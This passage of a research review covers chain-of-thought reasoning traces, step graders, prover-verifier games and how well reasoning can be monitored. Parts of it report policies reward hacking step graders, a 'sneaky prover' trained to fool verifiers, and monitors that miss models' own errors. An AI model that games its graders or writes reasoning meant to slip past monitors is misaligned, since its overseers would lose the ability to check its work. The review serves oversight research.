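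This explanation is plausible, but it also has to account for familiar problems, where the experiments' results already differ. Swapped traces raised accuracy on familiar Wilson mazes by 73 points, but on familiar 15-operation problems, accuracy was slightly lower with them than with no trace. So the number of sequential steps may matter more than whether the problem is new.

The form of the answer could also matter. A maze answer is a long list of positions, so the model can keep working on the route as it writes, whereas an arithmetic answer is a single number, and the model has to do all the work before writing it. But this can't explain why the maze model without traces scored only 10.0%, since it also wrote out the whole path.

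How well the models learned to write correct traces may matter just as much. The arithmetic models trained on about 51 million freshly generated problems, and at 15 operations, 98.3% of the model's solutions had both a correct answer and a valid trace. The maze models trained on 500,000 mazes, and the one trained on correct traces solved only 56.2% of random-wall mazes, even though its training data included that type. A faulty search may be worse than an irrelevant one because the model has learned to rely on it.

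A smaller experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much larger model with extensive earlier training, on 50,000 Wilson mazes.

| Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

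Correct traces now beat swapped ones on all five types. On the three types without loops, every correct answer from the model with correct traces had a valid trace, and on depth-first mazes this model scored 21 points higher than the one without traces. On Drunkard mazes, only 33.7% of its correct answers had a valid trace, and the model without traces did better. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these preliminary results as largely consistent with their main findings. But the ranking of correct and swapped traces, the most important comparison here, has reversed. Meaningful traces seem to help under a shift as long as the model can still write them correctly.

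No one has yet tested both correct and swapped traces on longer mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model with correct traces on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% on searches of the lengths it was trained on to 16.2% on searches of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. They did not train a model on swapped traces for comparison. If the number of sequential steps explains the disagreement, a model trained on swapped traces should lose its advantage on longer mazes.

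### Correct answers with invalid traces

Even a model trained only on correct traces can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. In the manatee problem, suppose the model calculates organs per manatee by adding the number of manatees per marsh to the number of ilea. It should have used the number of salivary glands instead of manatees per marsh, but both numbers are 21, so the final answer is still 14. The trace is invalid because it would give the wrong answer if the problem had a different rule for salivary glands.

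Correct answers with invalid traces were rare on familiar problems but common after the shift. Puduppully and colleagues found invalid traces behind 0.5% of the model's correct answers at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20, and 31.6% at 23. Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 352 were malformed. Another 384 had no formal or arithmetic errors, so a person would have to compare them with the problem to find the mistake. Similarly, 87.9% of the maze model's correct answers had valid traces on searches of familiar length, compared with 51.8% on the longest searches.

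The 31.6% figure probably overstates how often this would happen in ordinary mathematics. In 234 of the 750 cases, the model used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value or lead to the right result, and in another 119 it later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Such coincidences are common when quantities can take only 23 values and are often zero. With ordinary numbers, more of these mistakes would have produced wrong answers. The figure also depends on how well the model is trained. The benchmark's developers reported a model that gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 39.7% here. For that model, invalid traces could account for at most 23.2% of correct answers.

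An invalid trace also does not mean that the model found its answer in some other way. In the manatee example, 14 follows from the numbers on the page even though one step is unjustified. Puduppully and colleagues say that they did not measure whether the answers depended on the traces.

Trace validity also remained a good predictor of accuracy. In the reported counts for problems with 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to correct answers, compared with 32% of invalid ones. A program that checks traces against the problem would therefore still be useful on unfamiliar problems. However, a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of sound reasoning as the problems get longer.

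A valid trace can still mislead readers about how the model chose its steps. The benchmark's developers had noticed that models rarely calculate quantities they don't need, and took this as evidence of planning. But the training traces contained no unnecessary steps, and the question always asked for the last quantity in the chain. Puduppully and colleagues kept the problems and changed the question. In the manatee problem, for example, the first three steps are enough to find the salivary glands, but a model asked only for those tends to go on and calculate the organs as well, though it almost never calculates the walruses.

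In a version with many irrelevant sentences, changing the question raised the share of correct solutions to 20-operation problems that contained unnecessary steps from 1.3% to 9.6%. The researchers conclude that the lack of unnecessary steps reflects how the questions are posed. That conclusion is too strong, since about 90% of the solutions still had no unnecessary steps, but some of the apparent planning was clearly a habit from training.

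Leaving unneeded calculations out of the written reasoning had no clear advantage in accuracy either. The researchers trained another model to calculate every quantity in the problem, needed or not. It was less accurate than the original on problems with 20 operations (75.3% compared with 83.3%) but more accurate on problems with 23 (68.7% compared with 58.0%).

### Traces that people find easy to follow

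A trace can be valid and still be tiring to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared how much different traces help a model with how easily people can follow them. The questions were about overlapping events, such as where else someone worked while employed at a certain university. The researchers fine-tuned four models, with one to eight billion parameters, on four types of trace:

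- DeepSeek R1, a large reasoning model, wrote long traces.
- GPT-4o-mini summarised the R1 traces.
- GPT-4o-mini also wrote explanations based on them.
- A program produced short correct traces that named the relation in time and quoted the relevant fact.

They also asked 100 people to rate five examples each on scales from 1 to 5, with 25 people for each type of trace.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
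|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped to understand the conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Training on R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, although people found these traces the hardest to follow. Training on the program's traces, which people found easiest to follow, gave lower accuracy than training on the R1 traces, the summaries or the explanations.

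These results don't show that readability itself makes a trace less useful, because the R1 traces were also much longer and came from a far more capable model. They probably contained reasoning that the program's two-sentence traces left out. The summaries are better evidence about the effect of readability because they keep some of the R1 content in a readable form. People found the summaries nearly as easy to follow as the program's traces, yet the summaries were more useful for training. The ratings measure whether people felt they could follow the reasoning, not whether they could have found a mistake in it.

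In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), the same researchers tested whether the program's traces had to be correct. They made false versions that named the wrong relation and quoted the wrong fact but ended with the right answer. On the questions about overlapping events, one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 63.9% with the false traces and 52.9% with the correct ones. Correct traces worked better on questions from a search engine, where the same model scored 26.3% with them and 20.3% with false ones.

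Across all the reported models and question sets, training on correct traces beat training on false ones in four of seven comparisons, but beat training without traces in only two. Most of these questions require little more than finding a fact in a passage, so the results resemble those for short arithmetic problems, where a model can often answer correctly whatever it writes first. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the study can't show which traces would help after a distribution shift.

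### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some developers have replaced written reasoning entirely with latent reasoning, in which a model's intermediate steps are vectors, or lists of numbers that nobody can read. The best-known method, COCONUT, feeds the network's final internal vector back in as the next input instead of converting it into a word. Training starts with written steps and gradually replaces them with vectors.

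In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) try to explain why the method does well on some tasks and badly on others. The table gives the original COCONUT results as percentages. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, ProntoQA tests logical deduction, and ProsQA requires searching among many possible chains of deduction.

| Reasoning | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
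|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Latent | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| None | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Latent, without the gradual training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

Zou and colleagues argue that a written step commits the model to one option, while a vector can keep several open. That helps with a search but hurts exact calculation. Choosing a word also works like rounding. A disturbance too small to change the chosen word disappears when the model writes it, but in latent reasoning the disturbance passes into the next step. If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds fresh random noise with an average squared size of s, the average squared error after M steps is

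s × (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

After ten steps, this is about 27s if L = 1.1 but only 4.6s if L = 0.9, where it never exceeds 5.3s however long the reasoning gets. So latent errors grow without limit only if the network does not shrink them at each step. Rounding protects written reasoning only from small errors. A disturbance big enough to change a word puts a mistake in the text, and later steps may build on it.

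The theory suggests that latent reasoning should degrade more than written reasoning as exact calculations get longer. The benchmarks don't test this, because they involve no distribution shift, but their results show that latent reasoning depended heavily on written reasoning during training. When training didn't gradually replace written steps with latent ones, the latent model did worse on all three tasks than a model with no reasoning steps.

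Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested whether a model's answers depend on its latent steps. After ordinary training, they swapped reasoning between multiple-choice questions at test time. With written reasoning, accuracy fell sharply in all four models, for example from 75.2% to 37.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and between 53% and 75% of answers changed. With latent reasoning, accuracy barely changed (from 71.3% to 69.9% in the same model), and only 8% to 23% of answers changed.

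This is good evidence that the answers depended on the written text. But a swapped trace may contain the wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that the models were following each step. The result is weaker evidence that latent steps are useless in general, because the models had learned latent reasoning on ProntoQA's logic puzzles and may never have learned to use it for these general-knowledge questions.

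The researchers also tested whether models using latent reasoning learn shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was C about 75% of the time, then tested it on balanced questions. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, but about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% after balanced training. In another test, they trained the model on questions preceded by a passage containing information related to the correct answer. It then scored nearly 100% on new questions with such a passage, 13% without one, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model trained without these passages stayed slightly above 60% in all three cases.

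These are large failures under a shift, but the study does not show that latent reasoning caused them. The researchers did not give a model with written reasoning the same full training, and such a model could have learned the same shortcuts. Their closest comparison is the first pass through the training data, when the model still wrote out its steps. In tests where the passage was about a wrong answer, the model chose that answer about 20% of the time after the first pass and almost always from the second pass onwards. Latent steps replaced written ones during that period, but the model also saw every misleading passage again. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train a model with written steps on the same data for the same number of passes.

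## Experiments that reward correct steps or checkable reasoning

In the trace experiments, models learned by copying text that researchers had prepared. Developers can also let a model write its own reasoning and reward steps that are correct or easy to check. They then don't have to prepare a trace for every problem, but they need a reliable way to grade reasoning, including kinds they haven't graded before.

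### Grading each step

A process reward model (here, a "step grader") is a language model trained to estimate whether each step in a solution is correct. An outcome reward model (an "outcome grader") learns from labels that show only whether the final answer was right.

Uesato and colleagues give a real example that the two would learn from differently. Julia's boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. How much water does the boat take on along the way? The table shows a correct solution beside a shortened answer from one of their models. The grades are hypothetical probabilities that each step is correct.

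| Step | Correct solution | Grade | Model's solution | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 64 × 20/16 = 80 feet | 0.98 | 64 × 20/16 = 80 feet | 0.98 |
| Leak | 2/10 = 0.2 litres per foot | 0.97 | 2/10 = 0.2 litres per second | 0.08 |
| Total | 80 × 0.2 = 16 litres | 0.97 | 80 × 0.2 = 16 litres | 0.60 |
| Product of grades | | 0.92 | | 0.05 |

Both solutions reach 16 litres, so an outcome grader would learn to accept both. But the model's solution gets there only because it multiplies a rate "per second" by a distance in feet. If the question asked about the first ten seconds, that rate would give 2 litres instead of the correct 2.5. The main reason to expect step feedback to help after a distribution shift is that it penalises a method that just happens to work on the training problems.

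In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a model writes many solutions to the same problem, the grader scores each step, and the solution whose grades have the highest product becomes the answer. Developers can also use the grades as rewards to train the model that writes the solutions, called the policy.

### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues did both in 2022. To train a policy on step rewards, they generated 96 candidates for the next step with it, kept the one with the highest grade, and continued from there. They then trained the policy on the finished solutions. The table gives error rates in per cent on grade-school problems and on the less familiar pre-algebra problems. "Faulty trace" is the share of correct answers for which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

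| Training of the policy | Choice among 96 solutions | Faulty trace | Wrong answer | Wrong answer, pre-algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct answers | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 | 65.7 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 | 67.6 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome grader | 4.4 | 14.8 | 65.4 |
| Imitation of human solutions | Step grader | 3.5 | 14.1 | 67.7 |
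| Imitation, then step rewards | Step grader | 3.8 | 12.9 | Not reported |

On familiar problems, step feedback and outcome feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but policies rewarded directly for correct answers wrote more faulty traces. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because annotators often disagreed about which traces were faulty. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

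The outcome grader reduced faulty traces almost as much as the step grader did. Uesato and colleagues found that its judgements matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suggest that recognising a bad step is easier for the grader than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

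On pre-algebra, a fairly mild shift from the familiar problems, the type of feedback made no clear difference. With 633 problems, gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. The step grader had cut wrong answers from 22.3% to 14.1% on familiar problems, but on pre-algebra it did no better than a majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues trained a much stronger step grader from GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, compared with the 1,560 solutions that Uesato and colleagues used. The researchers mostly chose solutions that the current grader rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since the grader must have misjudged at least one step in each. Labellers stopped at the first mistake in a solution.

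The researchers then tested the graders on questions from exams too recent to be in the underlying model's training data. AP exams cover university-level material for American high school students, and the AMC is a mathematics competition. For each question, the graders chose among 100 solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Exam | Questions | Step grader | Outcome grader | Majority vote |
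|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The step grader did best on every exam, including chemistry and physics, although its labels came from mathematics. The outcome grader did slightly better than a majority vote, which uses no grader, on the familiar mathematics problems, but worse on all three AP exams.

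This is the clearest early evidence that step labels help a grader generalize, but the two graders were trained on different solutions. The outcome grader's training set was about ten times larger and drawn at random, while the step grader's consisted mostly of wrong solutions that earlier versions of it had rated highly. Step labels still worked better in a smaller experiment that trained both graders on identical solutions, but that experiment covered only familiar types of problem.

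The exam test also shows how the grader generalizes, not how a model trained on the grader's scores would. Lightman and colleagues never used those scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Suppose one solution in 10,000 contains a mistake that the grader scores very highly. When the grader chooses among 100 solutions, such a mistake will be among them only about 1% of the time. But if the scores are used as rewards, training reinforces the mistake each time it appears, and eventually nearly all of the model's solutions may contain it. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what its developers intended.

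### Policies trained on step rewards

More recent experiments show this risk is real. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained small policies on rewards from two graders that score reasoning steps. One policy's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was four points higher with a grader trained without labels than with rewards for correct answers. But training with a standard supervised grader collapsed, in one case in fewer than 50 updates. With a third policy, training eventually collapsed under both graders.

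Training with a step grader can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), researchers trained a small model without answer labels, using three published step graders in turn. Accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within 40 updates. Training itself creates a distribution shift for the grader, because the model's solutions become less like those the grader was trained on. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a step grader can also be biased or overconfident, since it is itself a learned model.

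Step rewards can work even when they are the only reward. In *rePIRL* (2026), a policy trained with only step rewards on MATH, a set of competition problems, performed about as well as a policy rewarded for correct answers, both on held-out MATH problems and on two harder competition benchmarks. The harder benchmarks test only a modest shift in difficulty, and step rewards gave no clear advantage on them.

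The evidence outside mathematics is more favourable. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis model trained on step and outcome rewards scored higher on two benchmarks than one trained on outcome rewards alone. The outcome-only model's outputs became less varied during training and its rewards stopped rising, so the step rewards may have helped mainly by keeping the model exploring. More exploration would improve learning for familiar and unfamiliar test questions alike.

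*HumblePRM* (2026) studies models that should hold back when an image is ambiguous. On ambiguous images, a Gemma model scored 59.0% before training, 55.4% after training with an outcome grader and 63.6% after training with a step grader. On clear images, the two trained models scored nearly the same (62.6% and 63.2%), so a test on clear images alone would have missed almost all of the difference between them.

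The graders in that experiment were small Qwen models that scored the reasoning of a policy from another model family. The result is good evidence that step graders can transfer between models, but weaker evidence about how the policy would handle images unlike its training data. Transfer between tasks looks harder. In *ToolPRMBench* (2026), many step graders trained on mathematics or web browsing had accuracy of around 55% or lower when they judged how models used software tools. Graders trained specifically on tool use did much better.

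### Rewarding a judge's reasons

For tasks such as creative writing, no program can check the answer, so developers often use a language model as a judge. The judge compares two responses, writes its reasons and picks a winner. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can pick the right winner for the wrong reasons. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. Experts rejected a response that broke the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also rejected it, but cited the other response's emojis and clearer labels. It gave none of the experts' four reasons, while the larger o3 gave three.

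The researchers broke each expert explanation into separate reasons and measured the share that a judge also gave, which they call rationale consistency. They then trained judges with the reward

reward = match with the experts' reasons × correct verdict

The second factor is 1 if the judge picks the right response and 0 otherwise, so good reasons get no reward if the verdict is wrong. When the researchers rewarded reasons alone, the judge's verdicts stopped following from its reasons. The table shows rationale consistency, in per cent, on tasks like those in training and on creative-writing tasks labelled by other annotators.

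| Judge | Familiar tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.05 | 23.85 |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 21.08 | 16.77 |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 37.18 | 25.26 |

Rewarding the judge for giving the experts' reasons raised consistency by 12.13 points on familiar tasks but by only 1.41 points on creative writing, a gain that could be chance with 207 test cases. Most of what the judge learned therefore did not carry over. Ordinary training, which rewards only verdicts, made the reasons worse, especially on creative writing. Compared with a judge trained that way, the judge rewarded for reasons was 16.1 points ahead on familiar tasks and still 8.5 points ahead on creative writing.

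Rewarding reasons also affected verdicts. During training, both types of judge picked the right response about equally often. On JudgeBench, a separate benchmark of difficult comparisons, rewarding reasons raised accuracy from 70.0% to 79.1% for a smaller judge and from 75.7% to 82.0% for a larger one. Supporters of legible constraints would predict this much larger benefit outside the training data.

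The experts' reasons also gave the judge information that the verdicts lacked, and comparisons with concept labels have the same problem. Wang and colleagues did not include a control to separate the effect of this extra information from the effect of having to state reasons.

They also used the judges to train policies. The policy trained with the reasons-based judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping error margins. The training did not reward the policies for the reasons in their own writing, and a judge with better reasons may simply have been harder to exploit.

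### When outcome rewards teach step checking

Wang and colleagues found that training on verdicts alone made a judge's reasons worse. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite in mathematics. The judge in this study reads a solution, reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It is rewarded only for that prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, a four-billion-parameter model's score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

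Training raised the judge's step score by 13.9 points when it wrote out its thinking before giving the labels, but a version of the same model that had to output the labels immediately improved by only 0.7 points.

Fan and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much the judge's thinking must reveal about which steps are correct, measured in bits:

information about steps ≥ U − h(e) − V

U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge starts thinking, h(e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate e, and V is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if someone knew exactly which steps were correct. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin flip (U = 1) and the judge is wrong 10% of the time (h(e) = 0.47). In mathematics, correct steps nearly guarantee a correct answer, so V might be 0.1, and the thinking must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits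 about the steps. If V were 0.6, this minimum would be negative, so the thinking might contain no information about the steps.

This helps explain the disagreement with Wang and colleagues. A judge of mathematics has to check the steps to predict the outcome well, but a judge of advertisements can often pick the winner at a glance from its format, which keeps U low. Tool-use tasks have a high V because an agent can fail by leaving something out even if every step it took was valid. On these tasks, the same training improved the judges' accuracy in finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points.

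Even in mathematics, the effect depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at predicting outcomes, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined. The researchers suspect it learned to tell that a solution was wrong without working out where. Jia and colleagues' theorem about outcome feedback doesn't rule this out, since it concerns rewards and not valid reasoning.

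### Longer reasoning without step rewards

Developers can also change how much a model reasons without grading its steps. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, trained a small language model to solve polynomial equations, rewarding only correct answers. They capped its reasoning at lengths from 128 to 4,096 tokens and tested it on mixed arithmetic, which was not in the training data.

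Accuracy on polynomials stopped improving at a training limit of 256 tokens, while accuracy on arithmetic kept rising up to 4,096. The pattern remained when every model could write up to 4,096 tokens at test time, so the training limit must have changed what the models learned. With the two lowest limits, rewards stayed near zero until the responses suddenly became shorter, and the models ended up answering with little intermediate reasoning. This worked for familiar equations but transferred poorly.

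Xue and colleagues offer a simplified model of how this can happen. A system has to find the coefficients of a linear equation from examples, and it repeats the same update k times before it answers. Its training inputs have one of two variances. Let a be the average of those variances and b half the difference between them. For even k, the best-fitting system's average squared error per coefficient on inputs with variance γ is

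(((a − γ)^k − b^k) / (a^k − b^k))²

At either training variance, a − γ equals b or −b, so the error is zero however many times the update runs. If the training variances are 1 and 3 and the test variance is 2.5, the error is 0.0625 with two repetitions and 0.0039 with four. More repetitions make it harder for the update to suit only the training variances, and the system becomes more like gradient descent, a general method that works for other variances too.

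The benefit does not require readable reasoning. Xue and colleagues also trained looped transformers, which pass their internal state through the same layers many times without writing anything down. On a task that involved jumping between positions in a sequence, accuracy on familiar inputs approached 100% with two loops, while accuracy on unfamiliar inputs kept improving up to about 44 loops. Some of the apparent benefit of chain of thought on unfamiliar inputs may come from repeated computation, although the arithmetic experiments with swapped traces showed that the content of the reasoning can matter too. The researchers do not expect the benefit in every case, since longer reasoning may not eliminate some shortcuts. They also tested only one small language model on one pair of topics.

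### Prover-verifier games

A grader's main weakness is that a policy may learn to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues tried to make graders more robust by training a model to attack them. Their method, a prover-verifier game, has three roles:

- The helpful prover writes correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- The sneaky prover writes incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
- The verifier, a much smaller model, estimates whether a solution's answer is correct.

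The two provers are the same language model with different prompts. In each round, a new verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers. The provers then train against that verifier, and their solutions are added to the next verifier's training data. This method requires known final answers but no labels for individual steps.

A prover's reward depends on how much more convincing its solution is than the average for that problem. The table shows the rewards for a solution that the verifier scores 0.8 above average and for any solution at or below average.

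| Solution | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| At or below average | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game is in equilibrium if and only if the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the verifier accepts all of them, and no incorrect solution can fool it. That guarantee doesn't extend to real networks, so the researchers measured how long new attackers took to find a weakness in the verifier.

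Attackers needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood every attack within a limit of 8,000 training steps. One trained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to some attacks until round four. Some attacks were of types the verifiers had not trained against, so this was a limited test under a shift in the attacker's behaviour. The questions still came from the same set of grade-school word problems, and the researchers did not study whether legibility carries over to other subjects.

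The method also depended on the difference in scale between the prover and the verifier. With a verifier trained on a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds, and the resulting solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

### Human checkers and the legibility tax

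The researchers then tested whether solutions written for a small model are also easier for people to judge. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over successive rounds. By the end, they were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct.

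The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for contractors to judge, which suggests that people and small verifiers miss similar mistakes. But this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, and the contractors had only 45 seconds. They might have caught more errors with ten minutes.

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the prover rewarded only for correct answers, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. Kirchner and colleagues think their measurement may exaggerate the tax, because the model had to use the same text as both its working and its proof. A model could instead work in whatever way gives the best accuracy and write a readable proof afterwards. They also caution that pressure on the content of a model's reasoning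 can make that reasoning less informative about the model's behavior.

### Translating a finished solution

Kim and Lee tested this separation. They trained a solver only for correct answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check, and it must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and tries to write a convincing proof of a different one. The table gives accuracy on grade-school word problems.

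| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

Translation avoided almost all of the loss of accuracy, because the translated solution had the same answer as the original 99.8% of the time. How much accuracy this saved compared with the ordinary game is less certain, because Kim and Lee's version of that game gave the prover no room to reason before it wrote its proof, and they acknowledge that this may have caused much of its low score. They also ran no tests with people, so the only evidence that the translations are more legible is examples that look shorter and better organised.

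The translation does not constrain how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if all the steps before it are new. If a solver had calculated Julia's leak in litres per second and reached 16 by luck, a translator could write a correct proof in litres per foot. The answer would rightly be accepted, but the solver would still get the question about the first ten seconds wrong, and no one could tell that from the proof.

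For the same reason, translation can't improve the solver's accuracy after a distribution shift. The solver is still the same network, trained only on outcomes, with any shortcuts it learned. Translation could still help people reject its wrong answers if the verifier or the human reader can find flaws in unfamiliar kinds of proof. Kim and Lee didn't test this, because they used only problems from the dataset they trained on. A developer who avoids the legibility tax this way gets answers that are easier to check, but gives up any influence that legible reasoning might have had on how the model solves problems.

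## Evidence from deployed models and human overseers, and what it means for design

Kirchner et al. and Kim and Lee each trained models to write text that others could check. Most current reasoning models learned to write their traces through rewards for correct answers, so any legibility is a by-product. Measurements of these models show how legible their traces are when developers don't aim for legibility, and studies with people show what overseers can do with such traces.

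### How useful current traces are to weaker models

Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They gave longer and longer openings of each trace to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which tried to finish the problem. They measured a trace's usefulness as the small models' average accuracy over all its openings. For example, if the small models succeed 20% of the time after reading a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 70% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the trace scores 55%.

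A separate evenness score measures how widely the points of first success are spread along the traces. It is low if a model tends to reveal the answer at the start or leave the crucial step until the end. The table ranks the models on both scores and on brevity, where 1 is best.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Usefulness | Evenness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
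| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 62 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The paper concludes that the highest-performing models write the least useful traces. This is too strong, since Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 rank near the top on both accuracy and usefulness. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between the two, but the overall ranks in its table give only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance with 12 models.

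Trace length matters more. Longer traces were more useful (a correlation of 0.68), although the models ranked similarly after a correction for length. *Monitoring Monitorability* likewise reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. People may prefer shorter traces. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, readers found DeepSeek-R1's long traces the hardest to follow, yet R1 ranks third here. A developer who optimises traces for small automated monitors could therefore make them worse for human readers.

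Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether complete traces were correct. On mathematics, these monitors raised fewer false alarms when they read traces from models with high usefulness scores. The monitors' F1 score was 0.83 on errors the researchers inserted into GPT-OSS-120B's traces, but 0.47 on the model's own errors. For DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 0.90 and 0.85. The models' own errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, so part of the drop may be due to harder problems. Still, a monitor's score on inserted errors can greatly overstate how well it will catch a model's own errors.

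On the science questions, usefulness did not predict the monitors' performance once the researchers corrected for length. They suggest that small monitors lacked the facts they needed, which clear reasoning can't supply. An overseer has the same problem when a model moves into a subject the overseer doesn't know.

Current rewards are unlikely to improve usefulness by accident. On problems that every model had solved, scores from two general reward models and a step grader had almost no relation to usefulness.

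None of this shows how legibility affects a model's behaviour. The 12 models differ in size, training data, architecture and rewards, and any of these could affect both accuracy and the style of the traces. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that more useful traces would improve monitoring. To isolate the effect of legibility, researchers would have to train two copies of one model on the same problems, reward only one for traces that help a weaker model, and compare their accuracy on problems outside the training distribution.

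### Monitoring frontier models

Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models, whose developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests such models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Monitorability is broader than legibility because a monitor can catch a forbidden action without reading any reasoning. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier model to review another's actions and reasoning text.

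*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight is likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

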